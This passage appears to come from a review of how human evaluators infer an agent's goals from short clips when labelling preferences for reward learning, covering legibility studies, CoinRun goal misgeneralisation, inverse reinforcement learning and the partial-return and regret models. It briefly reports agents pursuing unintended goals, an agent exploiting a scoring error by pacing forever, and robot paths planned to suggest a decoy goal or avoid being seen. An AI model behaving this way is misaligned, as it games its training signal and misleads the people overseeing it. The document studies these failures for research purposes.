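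*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that efficient motion can hide an agent's goal. Twenty people steered a circle on a screen with a joystick, while a program guessed which of two nearby objects they wanted and helped to steer. Halfway there, the researchers paused the trial and asked which object the program had inferred. People answered correctly in 54% of trials when the program took the most efficient direction, which is close to chance, compared with 96% for moderately legible motion and 99% for strongly legible motion. The two objects lay in almost the same direction from the starting point, which made the goal especially hard to infer from efficient motion.

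Evidence that people rate goal-revealing behaviour lower is more mixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people found the strongly legible motion the most intuitive, but rated it no better than the moderate version for collaboration (6.95 against 7.00 out of 10). Some found it too assertive. In *ELEGNT* (2025), which studied expressive movement in a non-humanoid robot, some participants considered the movements unnecessary and inefficient.

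But when Liu and colleagues tested 15 people with a real robot arm, legible motion made the task take 12% longer but raised the collaboration rating from 5.28 to 8.17. These people were sharing control of the arm, so knowing what it was about to do saved them effort. A clip evaluator doesn't get this benefit and may mainly notice the extra time. None of these studies used the ratings to train an agent, so the effect on clip labels is still an inference.

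### Corrections and competence

People can also teach a robot by stepping in when they think it is about to make a mistake. Like preference labels, these corrections depend on a guess about where the behaviour is heading. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Participants could grab the arm and guide it elsewhere at any point. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed plans.

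Each person supervised 64 placements. For half of the participants, the robot would have succeeded 75% of the time without help, and for the other half, 25%. Within each half, participants saw predictable, legible or deliberately illegible motion, with ten people in each of the six groups.

The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot too much and the incompetent one too little. They found the opposite:

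| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

With legible motion, people stepped in when an average of 16% of the path remained for the competent robot and 4% for the incompetent one. With predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

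Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether the robot needed a correction. Legible motion did help people identify the goal in other experiments, but the tasks differed. Dragan's viewers earned a higher score for deciding early, whereas Wang's participants could wait, and by the time they acted, the destination was usually clear whatever path the arm had taken. In some failures, the robot also missed every hole, so guessing which hole it was approaching would not have been enough to judge whether it needed a correction. With ten people per group, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect.

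The results, like those of Dandekar and colleagues' driving experiment, suggest that a movement's effect on feedback depends partly on the agent's record. People who had often seen the robot fail were slower to object. A training system that treats a missing correction as approval would therefore record some of the incompetent robot's failures as acceptable.

### Distracted observers

Evaluators who label hundreds of clips may not watch each one closely. Goyal and colleagues tested how distraction affected people who had to walk past a robot in a narrow hallway. Forty-five people gave the robot their full attention. Another 45 listened to a recording through earphones and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked.

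Attentive and distracted people both met three robot programs. Two signalled which side the robot would pass on and adapted to the person, while the third had no component for legibility. Attentive people rated both signalling programs as more competent than the third. Distracted people's ratings did not differ significantly between the programs.

The robot's motion nevertheless affected how the distracted people walked, although their ratings did not show it. With the two signalling programs, they and the robot settled into a comfortable passing distance 2.4 and 1.8 seconds before their closest approach, compared with 0.8 seconds with the third program. They also changed speed less abruptly with one of the signalling programs. The signalling programs also gave way to people more, so clearer signals may not be the only cause of these differences.

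A preference label is more like a rating than a way of walking, so if clip evaluators respond as these people did, distraction could make their labels less informative even when they have seen the relevant movement. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing every cost in the goal formula by λ, which makes the observer less certain. In the two-goal example, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of the right-hand goal after the sideways step from 0.77 to 0.64. They have not yet worked out how to estimate λ for a particular person.

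### Three assumptions

The formula requires a list of possible goals, and adding one can change which motion is more legible. Suppose the agent in the example might also be heading for a third goal at (5, 0), directly to the right of the start and also 5 units away. With equal priors, the sideways step now gives the third goal a probability of 0.55 and the true goal only 0.34, while the straight step gives the true goal 0.48. The straight step is now more legible, because exaggerating the motion away from one rival goal moves the agent towards the other.

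The list must also describe the right kind of goal. Goyal and colleagues tried a program that made the robot's destination legible, and attentive people rated it as less competent than the two adaptive programs that signalled a passing side. They already had a good idea that the robot was going to the other end of the hallway, but they needed to know which way it would step. Similarly, an evaluator may recognise where an agent is going without knowing what matters for the label.

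The formula also assumes that the agent is fairly efficient and that the observer knows what efficiency means for it. The five people who disagreed about HERB show how uncertain this can be even for a working robot. An agent that acts at random violates the assumption. The agent also may not be trying to help the observer. Yammanuru and colleagues plan paths that suggest a decoy goal or avoid being seen. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for generating motion at any chosen level from ambiguous to highly legible.

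Finally, the observer has to see the movement from the start. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that most work on legible motion assumes the observer sees the whole path. The formula compares the route so far with the most efficient route from the starting point, so someone who sees only the middle of a run can't make the full comparison. Even seeing the full path may not be enough if the camera points along the line of the sideways step, which makes the step hard to see.

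## Clips that fit more than one goal

An evaluator can see a whole movement clearly and still not know its goal. Jacob and Jeannerod (2005), in *The motor theory of social cognition*, argued that simulating someone's movements in one's own motor system is not enough to read that person's mind. They illustrated this with an imaginary surgeon, whom Jacob (2008) describes again in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?* Dr Jekyll removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients to cure them. As Mr Hyde, he makes the same cut in victims who are awake but paralysed, because he enjoys their pain. A film of the hand and the scalpel would look the same in both cases.

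### Immediate and further goals

Jekyll and Hyde both want to make the cut. That is their *immediate goal*, which is what the agent means the movement to achieve now. They differ in their *further goal*, which is what the cut is for.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar distinction between an "intention in action", which guides a movement while it happens, and a "prior intention", which the agent forms beforehand. In Jacob's example, the same press of a finger on a switch turns a light on or off, depending on whether it is already on, so someone who sees only the finger cannot tell which the person wanted. A prior intention does not determine the movement either, because a person who wants light can also ask somebody else to press the switch.

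Pacherie (2008) divides intentions into three levels, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) revisit them in *Intentions*. A distal intention sets the overall aim, such as removing an appendix. A proximal intention starts a particular action here and now, and a motor intention controls details such as grip and pressure. Jekyll and Hyde can have the same proximal and motor intentions and differ only in their distal intentions.

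Preference labels often depend on the agent's overall goal. When a household robot picks up a dirty cup, it may be about to wash the cup or throw it away. An evaluator who sees only the grasp has to assume one of these goals or judge the grasp alone.

### The argument and two replies

The surgeon illustrates a general argument about clips:

1. A goal determines what an agent would do in many different situations.
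2. A clip shows only a few of those situations.
3. If two goals call for the same actions in the situations shown, the clip is equally likely under both.
4. The clip therefore cannot shift the odds between them, and only the observer's prior beliefs can favour one.

If a clip is equally likely under two goals, the likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule the clip should not change how probable an observer thinks one goal is relative to the other. For example, an observer who thought a man with a scalpel was 1,000 times as likely to be healing as hurting should still think so after seeing him make a cut that is equally likely either way.

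A goal determines behaviour only in combination with beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, X and Y. Observers know that it wants the best average outcome, and they have seen X work for 40% of patients and Y for 60%. Two causal models of how blood pressure affects the outcome fit these results equally well, but they differ for new patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In one model, Y works for 80% of these patients and X for 20%. In the other, X works for 80% and Y for 40%. Observers cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose for the new patients because they don't know which model guides it.

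Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behaviour can sometimes rule out particular choices in a new setting. But evaluators have to use a clip to distinguish combinations of goals and beliefs, which is harder than distinguishing goals alone. For example, an agent that walks past a shop may not want anything there, or may think the shop is closed.

Research on fine movement challenges the claim that two goals would produce the same actions. Jekyll may hold the scalpel slightly differently from Hyde, so the likelihood ratio may not be exactly 1. However, viewers in Cavallo and colleagues' bottle experiments made little use of such differences, and some agents cannot produce them. For example, a game-playing agent that chooses from a short list of button presses can only press "jump" in the same way, whatever its goal.

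Another reply is that a clip shows more than movement. Jacob discusses a brain-imaging experiment in which people watched a hand grasp a mug, either on a table set for tea or on one where tea was over. Viewers could report that the person meant to drink in the first setting and to clean up in the second. Jacob points out that they might have worked this out from the table alone, before the hand moved.

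In Bayesian terms, the setting then supplies the prior and the grasp adds nothing to it. The argument still holds, but the reply shows that good priors can help an observer infer a lot about the goal. People know what usually happens after tea, but they have much less experience of what half-trained robots do with mugs. They may wrongly assume that a robot on a messy table is tidying it.

### Diagnostic steps on a shared route

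Evaluators can use a clip to tell two goals apart only if it includes a step where the two goals would lead the agent to act differently. Where a clip falls in the run can therefore matter more than how long it is.

Suppose an agent's run is 100 steps long and its goal is equally likely to be A or B. The routes to A and B are the same until they split at step 50, where the agent takes the correct turn 90% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the first 49 steps still has even odds between A and B, while one who sees only step 50 has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the goal the agent turned toward.

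Now suppose the training system cuts clips at random. A 10-step clip can start at any of 91 positions and a 20-step clip at any of 81:

| | 10-step clip | 20-step clip |
|---|---|---|
| Ends before the turn | 40 positions (44%) | 30 positions (37%) |
| Contains the turn | 10 positions (11%) | 20 positions (25%) |
| Starts after the turn | 41 positions (45%) | 31 positions (38%) |

If the two branches look alike, only clips that contain the turn are informative. An evaluator who goes by the turn when it is visible and guesses otherwise will identify the goal correctly 54% of the time with 10-step clips and 60% with 20-step clips. An evaluator who can recognise the branches does better, because clips from after the turn are also informative. This raises the share of informative clips to 56% at 10 steps and 63% at 20 steps. Knowing the map therefore helps more here than doubling the clip length.

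Simulations with more goals show the same uneven spread of evidence. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places by nearly the shortest route. One observer is a Bayesian program with a model of how the pedestrians move and a record of where each went on earlier trips. It picked the right destination in 30.2% of cases after 40% of the path, 34.8% after half, 67.7% after nine-tenths and 93.1% after the complete path. The last tenth of the path improved accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and the tenth just before the midpoint by less than 5. Routes to neighbouring places probably separate only near the end.

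An observer who knows an agent's habits can use them as a prior. Predictions from past trips alone, without any of the current path, identified 12.3% of destinations, compared with about 4% for random guessing.

### CoinRun

Sometimes a whole training run contains no diagnostic step. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. Its agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in every training level it lay at the far right, next to a wall.

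The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, though it could still dodge enemies and jump obstacles. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

No clip from training could have shown which goal the agent had learned. "Get the coin", "reach the wall" and "keep going right" called for the same moves in the training levels, so the likelihood ratio between them was 1 at every step. Watching entire runs, or all 100,000 levels, would not have helped. Prior beliefs would probably have misled evaluators too, because anyone who had played the game would have assumed that the agent's goal was the coin.

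CoinRun agents learn from the game's own score, without evaluators. But if evaluators had labelled clips from the same levels, their labels would have fitted a reward for approaching the coin and a reward for moving right equally well, so the training signal would have been ambiguous too.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to separate the remaining two explanations. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which fits "keep going right" better than "reach the wall". But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, produced its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Two parts of the agent fitted two different goals, neither of them the intended one, so the agent may not have had a single goal.

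Moving the coin creates diagnostic steps, some much more informative than others. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent did not seek out the coin, so it probably picked up most of its coins in passing.

Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in 55.5% of levels, while an agent whose goal is the coin collects it in 95%. If an evaluator starts at even odds, seeing the agent collect the coin once raises the odds that the coin is its goal to only 1.7 to 1, whereas seeing it miss once moves them to about 9 to 1 against. An evaluator who watched a few successes could easily become too confident.

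In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. Varying the position helped less in a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept going to the upper right corner instead of the cheese until they had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

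In another of their experiments, an agent's immediate goal could be mistaken for a step toward a further one. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. In a training clip, picking up a key would have looked like preparation for opening a chest.

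### Simplicity and rationality

When a clip fits more than one goal, an observer can use a prior that favours the simplest one, but which goal is simplest depends on who is judging. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that are simpler for the network or that bring reward more often during training. "Keep going right" may be simpler for a network because it doesn't require recognising a coin. A person may find "get the coin" just as simple, and it also explains why there is a coin in the game.

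The problem arises formally in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of working out a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) identified non-uniqueness as a key issue, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. Other rewards, such as one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side, favour the same behaviour in the observed situations but different behaviour elsewhere. An observer can tell these rewards apart by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

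That solution fails if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

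Armstrong and Mindermann also show that preferring simpler explanations does not remove the problem. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A realistic description of someone's values and biases needs a long program, whereas saying that the agent ignores its reward and does what was observed needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. Every explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length, because reversing both the goal and the way the agent chooses actions adds only two minus signs. For example, an agent that turns towards A may be competent and want A, or it may want to avoid A and always choose the worst action for that purpose.

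In the exponential choice rule from Baker and colleagues' account, the probability of an action depends on exp(βv), where v is the action's value to the agent and β is the agent's reliability. Reversing the signs of both gives exp((−β)(−v)), which is the same number, so an agent with the opposite values that tends to choose what it values least would behave identically. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so longer or more numerous clips cannot help tell the two agents apart.

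One could object that nobody seriously believes in agents that always do the worst thing. Requiring β to be positive, which means that better actions are more likely than worse ones, eliminates every mirror image in this model. The direction of the preference is then clear, but its strength is still ambiguous. An agent that takes the turning to A 90% of the time could have a β of 1 and a value difference of 2.2 between the goals, a β of 2.2 and a difference of 1, or any other pair with the same product.

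Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that current methods can work well on well-specified problems, and that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions about irrationality. They claim that such assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour. An evaluator watching clips can reasonably start by assuming that the agent is roughly competent, but this becomes risky when the agent has systematic faults. A robot that always drifts left because of a badly trained joint will seem to be heading for something on the left, and each new clip will strengthen that impression.

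An evaluator who always picked the worse clip would produce the same labels as a reliable evaluator with the opposite preferences. The Bradley–Terry model rules out the first kind of evaluator by assumption. This is sensible for deliberate choices, but it also means that if an evaluator consistently misreads clips, the mistake can look like a preference.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses examples to learn how agents behave when pursuing each candidate goal, including their regular mistakes, instead of assuming near-optimal behaviour. It then checks which of these patterns best fits a partial trajectory. It could learn that the robot with the bad joint drifts left whatever its goal is. But it needs demonstrations for each candidate goal, which designers rarely have for an agent that is still learning.

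### Language-model agents

It is less clear what to assume about agents built on language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that the rationality assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for these agents, even when those assumptions allow for random error.

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested how well classifiers could identify an agent's motivation and moral outlook from its behaviour. They prompted a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play 36 characters in a grid world. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". Because the researchers had assigned these traits, they could check the classifiers' answers.

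They identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, but the best classifier identified the moral outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Starace and Soule explain the gap with cases much like the surgeon's. A character may help a stranger out of compassion, because the rules require it, or to keep a balance between good and evil. Harmful acts revealed more about a character's outlook, and the classifier recognised chaotic evil characters 59% of the time.

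The researchers also redesigned the world so that encounters testing a character's values filled 81% of the grid instead of 30%, and they gave the classifiers the questions characters asked about their surroundings. Accuracy for one type of classifier rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%. Many of the added encounters may not have helped distinguish neighbouring outlooks, or the classifier may have missed the differences. A better classifier might do better, so the 34% is not a proven limit.

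The high accuracy for motivations did not hold when three other language models played the same characters. The original classifiers then identified the motivation only 59–64% of the time and the moral outlook 11–22% of the time. Researchers had also assigned the characters, and Starace and Soule kept only runs in which the model stayed largely in character, so goals may be harder to identify in agents whose goals emerge from training.

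## Where a clip starts and ends, and what the label counts

A diagnostic step helps an evaluator only if it falls inside the clip. Training systems usually cut clips to a fixed length, so a clip can start or stop halfway through an action. People don't divide what they watch into fixed lengths.

### Event boundaries

In 1973, the psychologist Darren Newtson introduced a simple way to study this. Viewers watch a film and press a button whenever they think one meaningful unit of activity has ended and another has begun. Their presses cluster at points called *event boundaries*. *The effect of spatial boundaries on memory in a virtual environment* reports that viewers agree closely with one another, and that they place the boundaries consistently even when tested again a year later. In *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events*, researchers measured agreement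 by splitting each film into one-second intervals and correlating each viewer's presses with the share of all viewers who marked a boundary in each interval.

According to Zacks and colleagues' event segmentation theory, viewers keep a mental model of the current event and use it to predict what comes next. They perceive a boundary when the prediction fails. *Development of Event Segmentation in Language and Cognition* lists changes that can cause this, including changes in the people or objects involved, the person's intentions and the direction of movement. Event boundaries and diagnostic steps should therefore often coincide. For example, Baker and colleagues' viewers could tell where a dot was heading when it turned, and a turn is also the kind of moment at which a prediction fails.

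Events also contain smaller events. Changing a bed, for instance, includes taking off the dirty sheets and putting on clean pillowcases. *Temporal dedifferentiation of neural states with age during naturalistic viewing* links this structure to goals and subgoals, and notes that viewers can mark either large or small units when asked. A clip of somebody pulling off a pillowcase may show a complete small event and its immediate goal but leave the larger goal unclear, since the person could be changing the bed or packing to move house.

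Large events last much longer than typical clips. Gold, Zacks and Flores (2017), in *Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory*, used boundaries that 208 viewers had marked in films of household activities. These were on average 17 seconds apart for preparing breakfast, 20 for planting window boxes and 27 for decorating a room for a party. If a robot's activity had the same rhythm, 7–12% of two-second clips cut at random would contain a boundary between large events, and the rest would start and end inside a single one.

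The placement of interruptions can affect what viewers remember. Gold and colleagues describe an experiment in which Boltz added commercial breaks to a detective programme. Breaks at event boundaries improved viewers' memory, while breaks in the middle of events made it worse. Zacks and Tversky found something similar when they taught people to assemble a saxophone. Instructions divided at the boundaries that experts had marked worked better than a plain video, and badly divided instructions worked worse.

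Gold and colleagues expected the same pattern when they marked points in their films with a bell, an arrow and a one-second pause. Marking the boundaries helped memory most, but marking the middles of events also helped, so a pause in the middle of an event is not always harmful.

These viewers eventually saw the rest of the film, whereas a clip evaluator never sees anything outside the clip. The experiments also measured memory and learning, not judgements about goals. The films showed people doing familiar things, but a half-trained robot may not do anything viewers would recognise as a complete event.

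### Cutting the two-goal path

The two-goal example shows how much evidence a cut can remove. Suppose the agent starts at (0, 0) and is heading for either (3, 4) or (−3, 4). It first moves one unit sideways to (1, 0), then one unit straight towards the right-hand goal, to about (1.45, 0.89). The table applies Dragan and Srinivasa's formula to three clips of this path, for an observer who considers both goals equally likely at the start of each clip.

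| Part of the path in the clip | Odds for the right-hand goal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both units | 7.0 to 1 | 0.88 |
| Sideways unit only | 3.27 to 1 | 0.77 |
| Straight unit only | 2.15 to 1 | 0.68 |

The odds for the whole path are the odds for its two parts multiplied together. An observer who sees only the straight unit loses the factor of 3.27 from the sideways unit, and nothing later in the clip replaces it.

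An observer can only interpret the agent's position as evidence of its goal by knowing where the agent came from. At (1, 0), the agent is already closer to the right-hand goal. But if the run had begun at (2, 0), the agent would have reached (1, 0) by moving left, and the odds would have been about 3 to 1 for the left-hand goal. The straight unit that follows would reduce them to about 1.4 to 1, still in favour of the left. A viewer who saw only that unit would favour the right-hand goal in both cases.

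Cutting clips at event boundaries might preserve more of this evidence, but the clips would then have different lengths. That causes trouble if evaluators compare clips by the sum of the rewards inside them. If every step has a reward of -1, a 12-step clip scores 6 points lower than a 6-step clip because of its length alone.

### Partial return and regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that evaluators count partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that evaluators instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Their measure uses the *state value* V, which is the return that the best possible behaviour would collect from a given situation onward. If the agent's actions have predictable results:

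regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V(start) is the highest total reward available when the clip begins. The sum in brackets adds the rewards the agent collected during the clip to the most it can still collect afterwards. Regret is V(start) minus that sum, so it is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car drives towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is already about to hit the wall but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 10:

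| | Driving at the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Value of the starting situation | 0 | −1 |
| Value of the final situation | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

An evaluator who counts partial return should prefer the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. The Bradley–Terry formula gives that choice a probability of 0.73. The regret model uses the same formula but replaces partial return with negative regret, so that lower regret is better. It gives a probability above 0.999 to choosing the escaping car.

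The models can also predict different preferences for uneventful clips. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4, because each step away wastes a move and requires another to undo it. The same problem arises in chess and football, where the reward comes only at the end. If evaluators counted partial return, they would have no preference between any two clips from the middle of a match.

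When chance affects the result, Knox and colleagues compare each action's expected value with that of the best action available. A clip of an agent buying a winning lottery ticket then has positive regret, because buying the ticket was a bad decision on average, but it also has a high partial return, because the agent won.

Regret accounts for what could happen after the clip ends, but not for what the agent intends to do, because V(end) assumes the best possible continuation. If a robot picks up a dirty cup and the best next step is to wash it, picking it up has zero regret even if the robot is about to throw the cup away. An evaluator who marks the clip down for this suspected plan is following neither the regret model nor the partial return model, so errors in goal inference can still distort labels when the training system assumes regret. Another model adds an estimate of the future to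 partial return.

### What people counted in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a game in which a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the run. Each move normally subtracts 1 point, or 2 on brick. Coins add 1 point and roadblocks subtract 1. The researchers explained these rewards to participants as money and let them drive the van before asking them to compare pairs of three-move clips.

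The researchers collected data from 143 people. They removed 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep over one in which it did not. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The researchers then calculated how well each model predicted the choices, using the same logarithmic penalty that training systems use to fit a reward model. Lower numbers are better:

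| Model | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |

The last column converts the penalties back into probabilities (a geometric average). The regret model predicts people's choices better, but neither predicts them very well. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, so the gap might be smaller for an ordinary set of clips.

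Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. Counting only partial return should not produce this preference, so it is good evidence that people considered where the clip began and where it led, even if the regret formula does not capture exactly how.

### What the labels can reveal

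A separate question is whether labels contain enough information to work out the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited labels, covering every possible pair of clips, would always be enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the evaluator's.

If people rank clips by regret and every clip is labelled, the training system can provably identify the best actions in every situation. Optimal actions have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the clips that nobody ranks below any other consist entirely of optimal actions.

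Labels based on partial return can fail to identify the best behaviour, even when there are unlimited labels. One reason is that clips have a fixed length. Suppose an agent can finish a task by a shortcut that takes one step with a reward of −10, or by a detour that takes two steps with a reward of −4 each. The detour is better because its total is −8. If each detour step has a reward of −6 instead, the total is −12 and the shortcut is better. Evaluators who see only one-step clips and always choose the higher partial return will prefer a detour step to the shortcut in both cases, so their labels cannot show which route is better.

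Two-step clips would distinguish these versions because they can show the whole detour. But Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar problem for any fixed clip length by making the detour one step longer than the clip.

Random mistakes by evaluators can help here. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, evaluators would choose the shortcut over a detour step about once in 400 comparisons in the first version and once in 56 in the second. With enough labels, a training system could use these error rates to work out the size of the detour's penalty, but this would rely on people making mistakes at exactly the rates the formula predicts.

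The other main problem arises when runs can have different lengths. A label depends only on the difference between two partial returns, so adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't affect the label when the clips are equally long, but it can completely change the best behaviour. If each step's reward is -1, an agent should reach its goal quickly. Adding 2 makes each step's reward 1, and the agent then does best by never finishing. A label comparing clips from the middle of two runs cannot show which of these behaviours the evaluator wants.

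One solution is to include clips in which the run ends early. Suppose one van reaches the destination on its first move and stays there, while another is still driving after three moves. If the system sets the reward to zero once a run is over, the two clips differ in how many moves count toward the reward. The label then gives information about whether an extra move is good or bad.

Early-ending clips made a large difference to the partial-return model in the delivery task. Knox and colleagues scored the trained behaviour on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is optimal. Without these clips, training with the partial-return model scored −12.7, while training with the regret model scored 0.999. With them, both models led to near-optimal behaviour when there were enough labels.

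The solution has a drawback because somebody has to decide that the time after a run is worth nothing, and evaluators may disagree. For example, a delivery van that finishes early can start another job, so they may value the time it saves.

The proofs show only that partial return can fail, and it was less of a handicap in further tests with artificial labels and early-ending clips. Knox and colleagues generated 100 tasks and trained each model on labels produced by that model. With 30 labels per task, regret led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 tasks and partial return in 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91.

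### Evaluators who do not know the best behaviour

The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes evaluators recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues accept that this assumption will be less true of people with less expertise. They designed the delivery task so that bad moves were obvious but the best route was hard to work out, and regret still predicted choices better. But the participants they kept had passed a test of the rules and practised driving the van.

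Evaluators of an unfamiliar robot may have much less information to judge it by, and they may disagree about how it should move, as people did about HERB. Their labels then do not measure regret for any single reward function.

Regret is also harder for the training system to use, because the system must at least approximate the best behaviour under each new reward function it tries. Knox and colleagues found this slower than fitting partial return. When they deliberately mismatched the labels and the learning method, assuming regret for labels based on partial return also did more damage than assuming partial return for labels based on regret. A designer who is unsure what evaluators count therefore has a reason to keep using partial return.

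### Mistaking advantage for reward

Training systems based on partial return work well, which is puzzling if people count something closer to regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. When evaluators follow regret, a system that assumes partial return learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage* rather than their reward function. An action's optimal advantage is its regret with a minus sign, so it is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for every other action.

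The agent in the earlier example loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. A step towards the goal and a step away both have a reward of −1, but their advantages are 0 and −2. An agent trained on the advantage is penalised immediately for going the wrong way, whereas one trained on the true reward has to discover that the step delayed its arrival. If the system learns the advantage perfectly, the best behaviour is the same under the advantage and the true reward. In Knox and colleagues' tests, a standard learning algorithm improved faster with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

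Small scoring errors can spoil this. Suppose the system wrongly gives a step to the left a score of +0.1 and correctly gives the step back a score of 0. The agent gains 0.1 each time it paces left and right, and can score higher by pacing forever than by finishing the task. If every such loop has a negative total instead, the agent will try to end the run, even in a task where it should keep going.

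Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid tasks. They compared agents that treated the learned scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and the best loop's total score predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Including clips that continue after the run ends reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the loop problem because the agent never adds up scores over time.

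The same reinterpretation applies to language models. When evaluators compare two answers from a chatbot, each answer is in effect a one-step clip, and developers commonly train the model as if the conversation ended there. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since an answer can affect the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it includes those later effects, as long as the evaluator considered them.

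### Getting evaluators to follow a model

Designers can also try to change how evaluators answer, so that the labels fit the model the training system already assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests three ways of doing this, mostly in the delivery task, without trying to change what people valued. The researchers showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of the two, or reworded the question.

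The table gives the percentage of labels that matched each model's prediction, for people who received the treatment and for a control group.

| Treatment | Intended model | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training on one task, labelling another | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
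| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the increases were statistically significant, while the two small decreases were not. The control groups always agreed more with regret than with partial return, which supports the earlier finding about what people count when nobody tells them what to count.

Displaying the numbers is impractical because calculating them requires the reward function that the system is trying to learn. Training people is more realistic, but the trained groups also answered a different question from the control group. The group trained on partial return was asked "which path has the highest score so far?" The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of asking people directly about the number.

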